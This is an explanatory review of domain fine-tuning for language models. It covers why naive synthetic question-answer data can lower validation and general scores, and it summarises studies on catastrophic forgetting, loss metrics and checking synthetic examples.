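# Domain fine-tuning of language models: why naive synthetic data can lower validation scores, and how to preserve general capabilities

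## What is domain fine-tuning, and what counts as a loss of performance?

Domain fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples from one field, such as law, medicine or telecoms, to make it better at answering that field's questions. Developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions, and many have another language model write the training examples. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) attributes this practice to the cost of human annotation. The fine-tuned model can score lower than the original on real questions from the field, on tests of general ability, or on both.

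### From text predictor to specialist

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the usual order of the stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce good responses to instructions, token by token. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when, for instance, a program confirms its answer to a maths problem.

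*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, documents each of these stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, then about 2.2 million SFT examples, then some 260,000 preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning. Other language models wrote much of that material. Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by language models instead of people, are therefore a normal part of training capable models, and their use alone cannot explain a fall in scores.

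Domain fine-tuning begins where that sequence ends. The developer takes the instruction-tuned model (the starting model) and runs another round of SFT on a much smaller set, often hundreds or thousands of examples. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

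where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. The training program works out how the loss would change with each weight, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this batch after batch. Note that the loss compares the model's predictions with one particular wording. Any probability that the model gives to a correct answer in different words counts as error.

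Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it, so the model computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on held-out data while training 3.1 to 12.6% as many parameters.

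### How developers generate question-answer pairs

The usual method starts from the field's own documents. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that automates it. The software splits a document into chunks, for example of at most 512 tokens with 50 tokens of overlap, and prompts a language model to write, say, three medium-difficulty questions with answers for each chunk. It can then apply three filters. In the first, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the chunk supports each answer, and the software rejects anything below 0.7. The second scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the third removes pairs that are too similar to ones already in the set.

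Synthetic data are naive if they are used for training with unchecked answers, uncontrolled variety, or no comparison with real questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for data generated without a self-validation step. One such step is to search the documents with each new question and keep the question only if the search finds the passage it came from. A dataset can pass all three of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' gates and still be naive in the broader sense, because none of the gates compares its questions with those that users ask.

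### Target gain and general drop

A validation set consists of real examples of the intended task that the developer holds out and never trains on. Write $A(\theta, V)$ for the accuracy on validation set $V$ of a model with weights $\theta$, with $\theta_0$ for the starting model and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned one. The target gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{gain}} = A(\theta_1, V) - A(\theta_0, V),$$

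and it is negative when training has made the model worse at its own task. The general drop averages the fall over $M$ tests $G_1, \dots, G_M$ from outside the domain:

$$\Delta_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[A(\theta_0, G_j) - A(\theta_1, G_j)\right].$$

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use both formulas with these signs, so a positive gain means performance improved and a positive drop means it worsened. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a larger model's correct solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy on the puzzle rose by 10.4 points, but accuracy on the other tests fell by an average of 29.2 points.

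Suppose a telecoms company tests its model on 200 real customer questions. The starting model answers 120 correctly, or 60%, and the fine-tuned model answers 108, or 54%. The target gain is −6 percentage points, or −6/60 = −10% of the starting score. With only 200 questions, chance could account for part of this gap. On general tests, the scores fall from 70 to 66 in maths, from 50 to 49 in instruction following and from 80 to 70 in coding. The general drop is (4 + 1 + 10)/3 = 5 points, or 7.5% of the starting average of 66.7.

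Some papers report changes in percentage points, some report relative changes, and some mix the two. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that offer computer users help without being asked, reports a rise in accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0% as "+16.7%", which is the change in points; the relative change is 29%. It also reports a rise from 0.537 to 0.601 as 11.8%, which is the relative change; the change in points is 6.4. Readers can only be sure which is meant by checking the two raw scores.

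### Three comparisons behind one claim

The claim that synthetic data hurt performance can refer to any of three comparisons. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model shows whether the developer should have fine-tuned at all. Comparing a model trained on real and synthetic examples with one trained on the real examples alone shows whether adding the synthetic examples helped. Comparing a model trained only on synthetic examples with one trained only on real examples shows whether synthetic examples can replace real ones.

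*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports all three comparisons for one task. It tests Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a retriever with 0.6 billion parameters rather than a chat model. The model searches 34,396 "skills" (short written procedures) for the ones an AI agent needs. The paper measures performance by Recall@10, the share of the right skills that appear in the model's top ten, averaged over 75 real tasks. *ProAgentBench* reports two of the comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 741 real training examples and 741 synthetic ones.

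| Comparison | Murtaza and colleagues, Recall@10 (%) | *ProAgentBench*, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fine-tuning against starting model | 57.8 against 60.4 (−2.6 points) | 62.1 against 57.3 (+4.8 points) |
| Real plus synthetic against real alone | 58.6 against 60.7 (−2.1 points) | – |
| Synthetic alone against real alone | 57.8 against 60.7 (−2.9 points) | 62.1 against 74.0 (−11.9 points) |

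The retriever did worse with synthetic data in every comparison, though the margins were small and the set of tasks was small. By contrast, training Llama on synthetic examples improved the starting model, even though the result was 11.9 points below training on real ones. A developer with no real examples would therefore have benefited from using the synthetic ones.

Synthetic data can also outperform real data. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compared equal amounts of original and synthetic data for training a small model. The synthetic data gave much better results on every dataset, probably because the model-written answers had better formatting and clearer step-by-step reasoning. Ashok and May gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones on eight datasets for fact-checking and for answering questions from given evidence. Replacing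 up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the final 10% caused severe declines. Because the experiment compared mixes of training data, it doesn't show whether any of the models performed worse than before fine-tuning.

### Why a synthetic validation set can mislead

A developer who has no real questions to validate on may hold back part of the generated set instead. For example, the sample settings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues give for their library shuffle the accepted pairs and split them 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. Falling loss on the held-out part shows that the model has become better at predicting what the generator writes. If several pairs come from one chunk, a random split will also tend to put some in training and others in validation, so the model is validated on passages that its training pairs already covered.

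Real users' questions often differ from synthetic ones. Van Elburg and colleagues compared questions from people with questions written by GPT-4o for four document collections. In three of the four, the synthetic questions were more specific and technical, while people's questions were often general or vague. The systems tested, which search for documents and use them to answer, consistently scored lower on the human questions. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) also warns that generated examples often miss the structure and quirks of legal filings and medical records.

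In a second experiment, Murtaza and colleagues trained the same retriever with LoRA on 13,271 rows, all but 157 of them synthetic. Recall@10 rose from 53.4% to 57.7% on 2,414 held-out synthetic tasks. It fell from 54.9% to 50.7% on 21 real tasks from one benchmark, and from 85% to 65% on 10 real tasks from another. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but a developer who tested only on the synthetic tasks would have seen only the improvement. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 4 31B, a model that also reads images. After synthetic fine-tuning, its estimates of quantities such as plant count and the sun's position improved modestly on synthetic data but became worse than the starting model's on real data, while Qwen3.5 27B got worse on both.

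Even with the right questions, loss and accuracy measure different things. Researchers often report loss as perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp(\mathcal{L}),$$

which is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty and 2 when it is, on average, as unsure as between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order. Both average over all the tokens of the reference answer, whereas correctness may hang on one. Take an invented answer of 20 tokens in which a single token, a frequency limit, decides whether the answer is right. Before training, the model gives that token probability 0.6 and each of the 19 others 0.5. Afterwards it has picked up the house style and gives the others 0.9, but the correct limit has sunk to 0.3 and a wrong one stands at 0.6. The loss has fallen from 0.68 to 0.16 and perplexity from 1.98 to 1.17, and the model now gives the wrong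 limit. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show mathematically that choosing by perplexity does not always pick the more accurate model.

Experiments disagree about how well validation loss predicts task performance. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 SFT runs, mostly on maths, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and task accuracy among post-trained models. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues scored about 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customer tasks and found that, among runs with the same model, dataset and method, lower loss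 went with higher judged quality (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88).

The difference arises partly because every answer in their training data had already passed the same kind of evaluation that later scored the models, so a model that predicted those answers well came close to doing the task well. With naive synthetic data, predicting the answers well doesn't imply doing the task well. Loss was also a weaker guide to scores across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but scored worse. Validation loss is a reasonable guide for choosing a learning rate within one project, but weak evidence that a model has become better at real questions.

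### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an early example of the general drop in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all, then on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Both sets of facts depended on the same weights, so adjusting the weights for the new problems disrupted the old answers. In a companion experiment with two lists of paired items, the network learned both lists when it trained on them together, but lost the first when it trained on the second afterwards. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting, though Chen and colleagues note that language models typically do not lose everything they learned in pretraining.

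SFT has the same weakness, and the KL divergence makes it visible. This quantity measures how far a probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and its value depends on direction. If $p$ splits its probability 50/50 between two answers and $q$ splits it 90/10, then $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.51 and $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.37. For whole answers, Chen and colleagues write the SFT loss as

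$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers, $\pi^*$ is the distribution that the reference answers come from, and $H(\pi^*)$ is the entropy, or spread, of $\pi^*$, which training cannot change. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the model towards whoever wrote the answers. The formula has no term for what the starting model could do on other prompts.

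Two remedies follow from this. One is replay, which mixes general or earlier training data into the domain set so that the model trains on old and new material together, as in the experiment with the lists. The other is to change where the answers come from. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Answers from any other source are off-policy, including those written by people, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

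## How often does domain fine-tuning lower scores, in the domain and outside it?

No reliable figure exists for how often domain fine-tuning lowers scores. Researchers often report losses in papers that propose a remedy, which gives them reason to choose tasks on which ordinary fine-tuning does badly. Still, losses are not rare. Three 2026 studies ran ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline on medical, financial, legal, psychological and coding tasks. Of the 30 scores they report, 18 rose and 12 fell, by between 0.2 and 18.8 points. Several of the falls followed training on real examples, so synthetic data cannot explain all of them.

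### Losses after training on real examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples at a time from existing datasets in four fields. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step reasoning for the examples that lacked it, so the training answers were partly synthetic, though the tasks were not. They used LoRA, trained for three passes (epochs) through the data, and averaged three runs. They then repeated the training with 9,000 randomly chosen general examples added to the 1,000.

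| Task (accuracy, %) | Llama: start | Llama: 1,000 domain | Llama: plus 9,000 general | Qwen: start | Qwen: 1,000 domain | Qwen: plus 9,000 general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 56.7 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| MMLU-Med (medical knowledge) | 72.3 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| FPB (sentiment of financial news) | 81.7 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
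| TFNS (sentiment of financial tweets) | 57.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Headline (news about gold prices) | 78.5 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 80.9 |
| ContractNLI (what a contract implies) | 59.9 | 41.1 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| PrivacyQA (privacy policies) | 57.9 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| RSDD (signs of depression in posts) | 78.8 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
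| Average | 67.9 | 68.7 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

Training on domain data alone raised both models' average scores by less than a point, but scores on some individual tasks rose or fell by much more. On ContractNLI, where the model must decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, Llama lost 18.8 points while Qwen gained 2.9. On FPB, Qwen lost 7.9 points and Llama only 1.6. The large losses therefore depended on the model as well as the data.

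Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of a small training set at the expense of the general task. Their control experiment only partly supports this. Training Llama for 30 epochs instead of three lowered its scores further on MedMCQA (to 54.8%), MMLU-Med (69.3%) and Headline (80.3%). But its score on ContractNLI, the task with the largest loss, rose slightly to 43.4%, when overfitting should have lowered it. Some of Qwen's loss on FPB could instead come from mismatched labels, because part of the financial training data used a seven-step sentiment scale while the test used three labels.

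Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's score can depend on the amount of training data. On TFNS, Llama's score fell from 57.2% to 54.6% after training on 100 examples, but it reached 69.3% with 1,000 examples and 70.9% with 2,000.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning*, trained on even less, using 66 real examples from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The task was to predict what a short program returns, and they tested on 108 newer examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 45.4% to 36.1%, or ten fewer correct answers, and the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 45.4% to 38.9%, or seven fewer. OpenCoder-8B rose from 25.9% to 27.8%, or two more. With so few test questions, chance could account for much of any one of these changes. On a second task, writing programs, the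 researchers had 713 training examples, and all three models improved by 0.2 to 4.4 points.

These runs started from base models. On both tasks, every instruction-tuned version scored higher without further fine-tuning than the fine-tuned base model did. On program outputs, for example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 55.6%, and the fine-tuned base model scored 36.1%. The runs don't measure how much fine-tuning would improve an instruction-tuned model on the target task.

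Ye and colleagues also suspect overfitting. But if they trained on the 66 examples with their published settings (two epochs in batches of 24), the model was updated only about six times, which gave it little opportunity to memorise anything. Another possible cause is a change in how the model formats its answers.

Their paper also directly compares synthetic examples with real ones. Its method, Domino, learns input vectors that capture what the real examples have in common, then uses them to steer the instruction-tuned model into generating new problems, which the same model solves. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on as many Domino examples as there were real ones, it scored 34.3%, two fewer correct answers than with the real examples. Both sets left the model well below its starting score. Trained on the full synthetic set, which the researchers filtered from 40,000 generated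 problems, it reached 56.5%. The number and variety of examples seem to have mattered much more here than whether they were synthetic. Scores also fell after training on human-written answers to maths and programming problems (the MATH and MBPP datasets), which suggests that a drop doesn't require synthetic data.

### When general examples help

The 9,000 general examples in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from CoT Collection, a set of 1.8 million instructions with answers that include reasoning. Adding a random sample raised Llama's average from 68.7% to 74.3% and turned its 18.8-point loss on ContractNLI into a 6.6-point gain. The same sample lowered Qwen's average to below its starting score and nearly doubled its loss on FPB to 14.9 points.

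Choosing the examples more carefully gave better results, though not with every method. The researchers' own method scores each general example $x_j$ by how closely its effect on the model resembles that of the domain examples in the set $D$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i \in D}\langle g(x_i), g(x_j)\rangle.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the model's summed outputs on $x$, the direction in which moving the LoRA weights would change those outputs most. A high score means that training on $x_j$ should change the model in roughly the same way as training on the domain data. After a first filter based on text similarity, which takes less compute, the software keeps the 9,000 examples with the highest scores. This brought the averages to 76.6% for Llama and 78.6% for Qwen, with every task above its starting score. LESS, an older selection method, lowered Qwen's FPB score by 19.8 points.

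The extra data also meant ten times as many training steps, but the 30-epoch control had a similar number of steps and averaged only 69.5%, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. On the medical and legal tasks, the team also applied a technique called TAIA when testing the models trained on mixed data. TAIA is meant to make models more tolerant of mismatched training data, so it may account for some of the recovery on ContractNLI.

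### Synthetic data for German law and telecoms

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, report both a loss and large gains from fully synthetic data. They had GPT-4 write question-answer pairs from German statutes in two ways. The naive set came from one open-ended prompt per section of law, and the researchers used all 15,734 pairs unchecked. For the graded set, they asked for four kinds of question:

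- what a clause provides
- what a client might ask without naming the law
- how the law applies to a short scenario
- how two or more sections apply together

A reviewing model then removed pairs that were unanswerable, unsupported by the statute or redundant, leaving 23,905 of 31,777.

Section 857 of the Civil Code (BGB), under which possession passes to the heir, illustrates the difference. The naive prompt produced a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. In one of the graded questions, an heir cannot yet travel to a dead tenant's locked flat, while an acquaintance removes valuables and claims that the heir does not possess them.

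The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on each set with the same LoRA settings. They tested the models on questions about BGB sections excluded from training and about LegalMC4, a collection of legal documents from the web. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers.

| Model and training data | LegalMC4, open (%) | BGB, open (%) | LegalMC4, multiple choice (%) | BGB, multiple choice (%) |
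|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Naive set | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Graded set | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, start | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Naive set | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Graded set | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

Llama's 7.6-point loss on LegalMC4 is about three standard errors on 732 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its other two losses are small enough to be noise. The same naive data raised Gemma's score on open BGB questions by 9.8 points, so again the data alone did not determine the outcome. The graded set improved all eight scores.

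This is good evidence that synthetic data can work, but it does not show what made the graded set better, because the two sets differ in size, question types and filtering. Bashir and colleagues also do not say who wrote the test questions. If a model did, the test could overstate the gains, as synthetic validation sets often do. The scores are consistent with this: after graded training, Gemma narrowly beat GPT-5 on open BGB questions (76.4% against 74.7%) but trailed far behind it on open LegalMC4 questions (54.5% against 77.2%). Because the BGB test covered sections absent from training, the model cannot have learned their content from the training pairs. It more likely learned to use what it already knew, or to answer in the form the grader expected.

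The telecoms result in *It's All Training* (2026) comes from a much smaller model and far more training text. The model has 600 million parameters and was first trained from scratch on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, with no separate instruction-tuning stage. To adapt it to telecoms, the researchers collected about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles on the subject and 90 million tokens of mobile-network standards from 3GPP. From these they generated some 460 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, open questions and exercises for memorising facts.

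Accuracy on TeleQnA, a benchmark of telecoms questions, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The share of the model's statements that the 3GPP standards supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 graded answers to 50 questions on a 100-point scale, and the average rose from 27.8 to 67.8. A version trained only on the Wikipedia material averaged 58.7, so the standards accounted for some of the gain. The model improved mostly by getting technical details and acronym expansions right, where the starting model tended to invent plausible wrong answers.

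A developer with a few hundred question-answer pairs and a capable 8-billion-parameter model probably won't get the same result, because the telecoms model had a lot to learn and a lot of data to learn from. All of these tests cover telecoms, so they don't show how the training affected the model's performance outside that domain.

### Losses outside the domain

Bashir and colleagues checked general ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and three versions of the science-question benchmark ARC (easy, challenging and translated into German). Llama's general score fell by 0.2 points with the naive set and 0.8 with the graded set. Gemma's average did not change with the naive set and rose by 1.6 points with the graded one. The naive set did the most damage to Llama's legal answers but had almost no effect on its general scores, so scores in the target domain and general scores can fall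 independently.

However, all four general tests are multiple-choice and would not detect a decline in coding, writing or following instructions. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also low, at 0.00001, one fiftieth of the rate that Wang and colleagues used. General scores fell far more in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, so this stability is not guaranteed.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured losses on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers. The score, MC2, is the share of the probability a model assigns to the listed answers that goes to the true ones. Paramkusham fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models with LoRA on public datasets, using 9,502 examples for healthcare and 15,000 each for law and finance. The healthcare and legal data consist of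 medical exam questions, expert-labelled research abstracts, court cases and contracts, so synthetic data did not cause the changes in those two domains. The finance data have more mixed origins.

| TruthfulQA MC2 (%) | Start | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

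Each figure is the average of three runs. Gemma lost 6.9 points after healthcare training and 5.6 after finance, while Llama gained about 2 points from both law and finance. None of the three models had the small, uniform drop that an average across all models and fields would suggest.

Paramkusham then repeated the training after deliberately corrupting about 60% of the examples by adding misleading statements to the questions and, for some of the financial data, changing the correct label. TruthfulQA scores were within about a point of those after training on clean data. At least in this experiment, the quality of the domain data had little effect on the drop in scores outside the domain.

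A second test measured how often the models failed to refuse 200 harmful requests. Gemma's rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training, and Llama's rose from 8.5% to 10.2% after legal training. Llama's rate after training was first scored as 70.2%, because the program looked for phrases such as "I can't" and missed those with a curly apostrophe. When a score drops suddenly, reading some of the answers before looking for a cause can catch this kind of error.

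### Do stronger models have more to lose?

Several of these researchers suggest that fine-tuning does more harm where a model is already good. Ye and colleagues say this about the program-output task, and Wang and colleagues think Qwen's higher starting scores made it more sensitive to poor general examples. This is plausible, because a model that already answers better than its training examples would get worse by copying them.

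In some of the results, models with higher starting scores lost more or gained less. Gemma-2 2B had the highest TruthfulQA score of the three small models and lost the most. The two Qwen coders started well above OpenCoder and fell, while OpenCoder rose slightly. The telecoms model started low and gained a lot. With the naive legal data, Llama 3.1 started ahead of Gemma 3 on both open-ended tests, but its scores fell on both while Gemma's rose.

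Wang and colleagues' table allows a better test of whether stronger models lose more, because both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same eight tasks. If stronger models do lose more, the model with the higher starting score should have the worse change on each task. This happens on four tasks (MMLU-Med, TFNS, PrivacyQA and RSDD) and not on the other four, as would be expected by chance. Comparing tasks within each model also gives a mixed result. For Qwen, the correlation between starting score and change is −0.82, so it lost most where it had been strongest. For Llama, the correlation is near zero (0.07), and its worst loss came on a task where it was fairly weak.

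Even Qwen's correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that starts at 94.6%, as Qwen did on RSDD, can gain at most 5.4 points but can lose far more. Measurement error biases the correlation in the same direction. If luck raises the starting score, it also makes the later change look worse, because the change is the final score minus the starting one. Eight tasks are too few to distinguish a real effect from the score ceiling and measurement error.

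The models also differ in family, size and earlier training, so any of these could explain an apparent effect of starting strength. None of these studies varied only a model's starting strength. One way to do so would be to fine-tune successive checkpoints from a single model's training on the same examples and see whether the later checkpoints' scores fall more.

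## Which faults in synthetic examples lower validation scores, and which repairs work?

Bashir and colleagues changed several properties of the data at once when they compared naive and graded legal questions. Other experiments, which come closer to isolating a single property, point to three faults: wrong answers, a uniform format, and questions that cover too little of what users ask. Wrong answers can make a model worse than it was before training, but a weak model can still learn a lot from a stronger model's imperfect answers.

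### Wrong answers

SFT raises the probability of every token in a reference answer, whether or not the answer is true. If the generator often invents admission requirements, the fine-tuned model learns to invent them too, in the same confident style.

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, traced errors from a fine-tuned model back to its training data. The model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, was meant to advise students who want to study abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote all 2,676 conversations, using question templates that software filled with random countries, degrees and universities. Hosen's scripts checked the data's structure and looked for duplicates, and found almost nothing wrong, but they did not check any facts. Some questions made no sense, such as one about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme.

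Hosen trained on 2,274 of the conversations with LoRA for three epochs, then compared the model with the original on 50 held-out prompts. A judge model from another family compared the answers without labels identifying their source, and preferred the original's on 46% of prompts and the fine-tuned model's on 18%. The average accuracy rating fell from 2.14 to 1.74 out of 3. However, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to Gemini's reference answers, so a test of similarity to those references would have shown an improvement.

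The fine-tuned model made four factual errors, identified by checking official sources, on prompts where the original model had made none. For example, it claimed that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. Generally, they are not eligible and must hold separate health cover. A training answer contained the same mistake, but with a wait of 12 months. In a random sample of 40 training answers, a judge model found clear errors in 11 (28%), or in 16 (40%) including less certain errors.

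This makes the training data a likely cause but does not prove it. Hosen chose the audited prompts from those where the judge had rated the two models differently, and 16 of those 18 favoured the original, so the four errors do not measure how often each model is wrong. Some matches with the training data are also loose. For example, the fine-tuned model wrongly stated that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general graduate admissions test, while the matching training answer invents requirements for the non-existent data science degree. When more than a quarter of the training answers contain errors, a search for a similar error will often find one by chance.

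Hosen says the evidence supports this cause but does not establish it, and proposes a better test that compares the two models on questions where the related training answers are known to be correct. If the fine-tuned model still does worse on those questions, wrong training answers cannot be the whole explanation.

### Training on checked examples

Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, trained models to write spreadsheet formulas from plain-English descriptions, using checked and unchecked versions of the same data. They took 7,833 real formulas from public Excel workbooks and had GPT-4 describe each one, so any mistakes were in the descriptions, not the formulas. A wrong description teaches the model to answer one request with the formula for another.

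GPT-4 then checked the descriptions in three ways. In the output check, it predicted the formula's results from the description alone, and software compared its predictions with the real results. In the program check, it wrote a Python program from the description, and software compared the program's results with the formula's. In the judgement check, it decided whether the description was accurate.

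The test had 139 tasks from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The scores are pass@5, the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts gives the right results.

| Training data | Examples | Phi-2 (2B) | Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Unchecked | 7,833 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Output check | 2,266 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
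| Program check | 4,095 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Judgement check | 5,246 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The unchecked data lowered GPT-4's score by 0.04, while the program-checked data raised it by 0.05 with about half as many examples. That gap of 0.09 is 12 or 13 tasks. Most of the other differences between checked and unchecked data are only one to three tasks, which could easily be chance. Mistral did slightly better with the output check and slightly worse with the other two checks.

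The checks also left simpler examples, because GPT-4 could not always reproduce a complicated formula, even from a good description. With the program check, the average number of function calls per formula fell from 1.03 to 0.86.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on the rejected examples. GPT-4 scored 0.37 when trained on the 2,266 examples that passed the program check and 0.32 when trained on the 3,738 that failed it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.31 and 0.24, respectively. The accepted examples were more useful, but they were also simpler, so this comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from accuracy.

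### How much damage can a few bad answers do?

In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced 20% of the answers in two good datasets with long but sloppy and unhelpful ones, then trained Mistral-7B-Base-v0.2 on each resulting set of 2,000 examples. GPT-4-Turbo had written the original answers and the questions, each of which combined two skills. It had listed the skills itself for one dataset and extracted them from an older set of instructions for the other.

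They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Dataset | Original answers | 20% short answers | 20% poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills listed directly | 36.18 | 31.61 | 24.60 |
| Skills from older instructions | 31.57 | 23.93 | 0.77 |

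Poor answers lowered the score by about a third with one dataset and almost to zero with the other, so the same proportion of bad answers can do more or less damage depending on the rest of the data. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, the model that had scored almost zero dropped only from −43.46 to −47.50.

The researchers asked for poor-quality answers, not factual errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence of harm from careless answers than from false ones. They also started from a base model and tested it on general chat. An instruction-tuned model that already gives good answers might respond differently to the same examples.

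### When checking adds little

Chan, Pu and colleagues (*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, 2024) found no significant benefit from removing wrong answers. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to turn questions into SQL database queries, using answers written by a teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They compared the teacher's answers with known correct ones and trained on checked and unchecked sets. Checking did not help noticeably, even when both sets were the same size.

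They suggest two reasons. A weaker model may still learn from a stronger model's wrong answers, and filtering may reduce variety. The filter removed about 10% of the questions altogether because the teacher could not answer them correctly.

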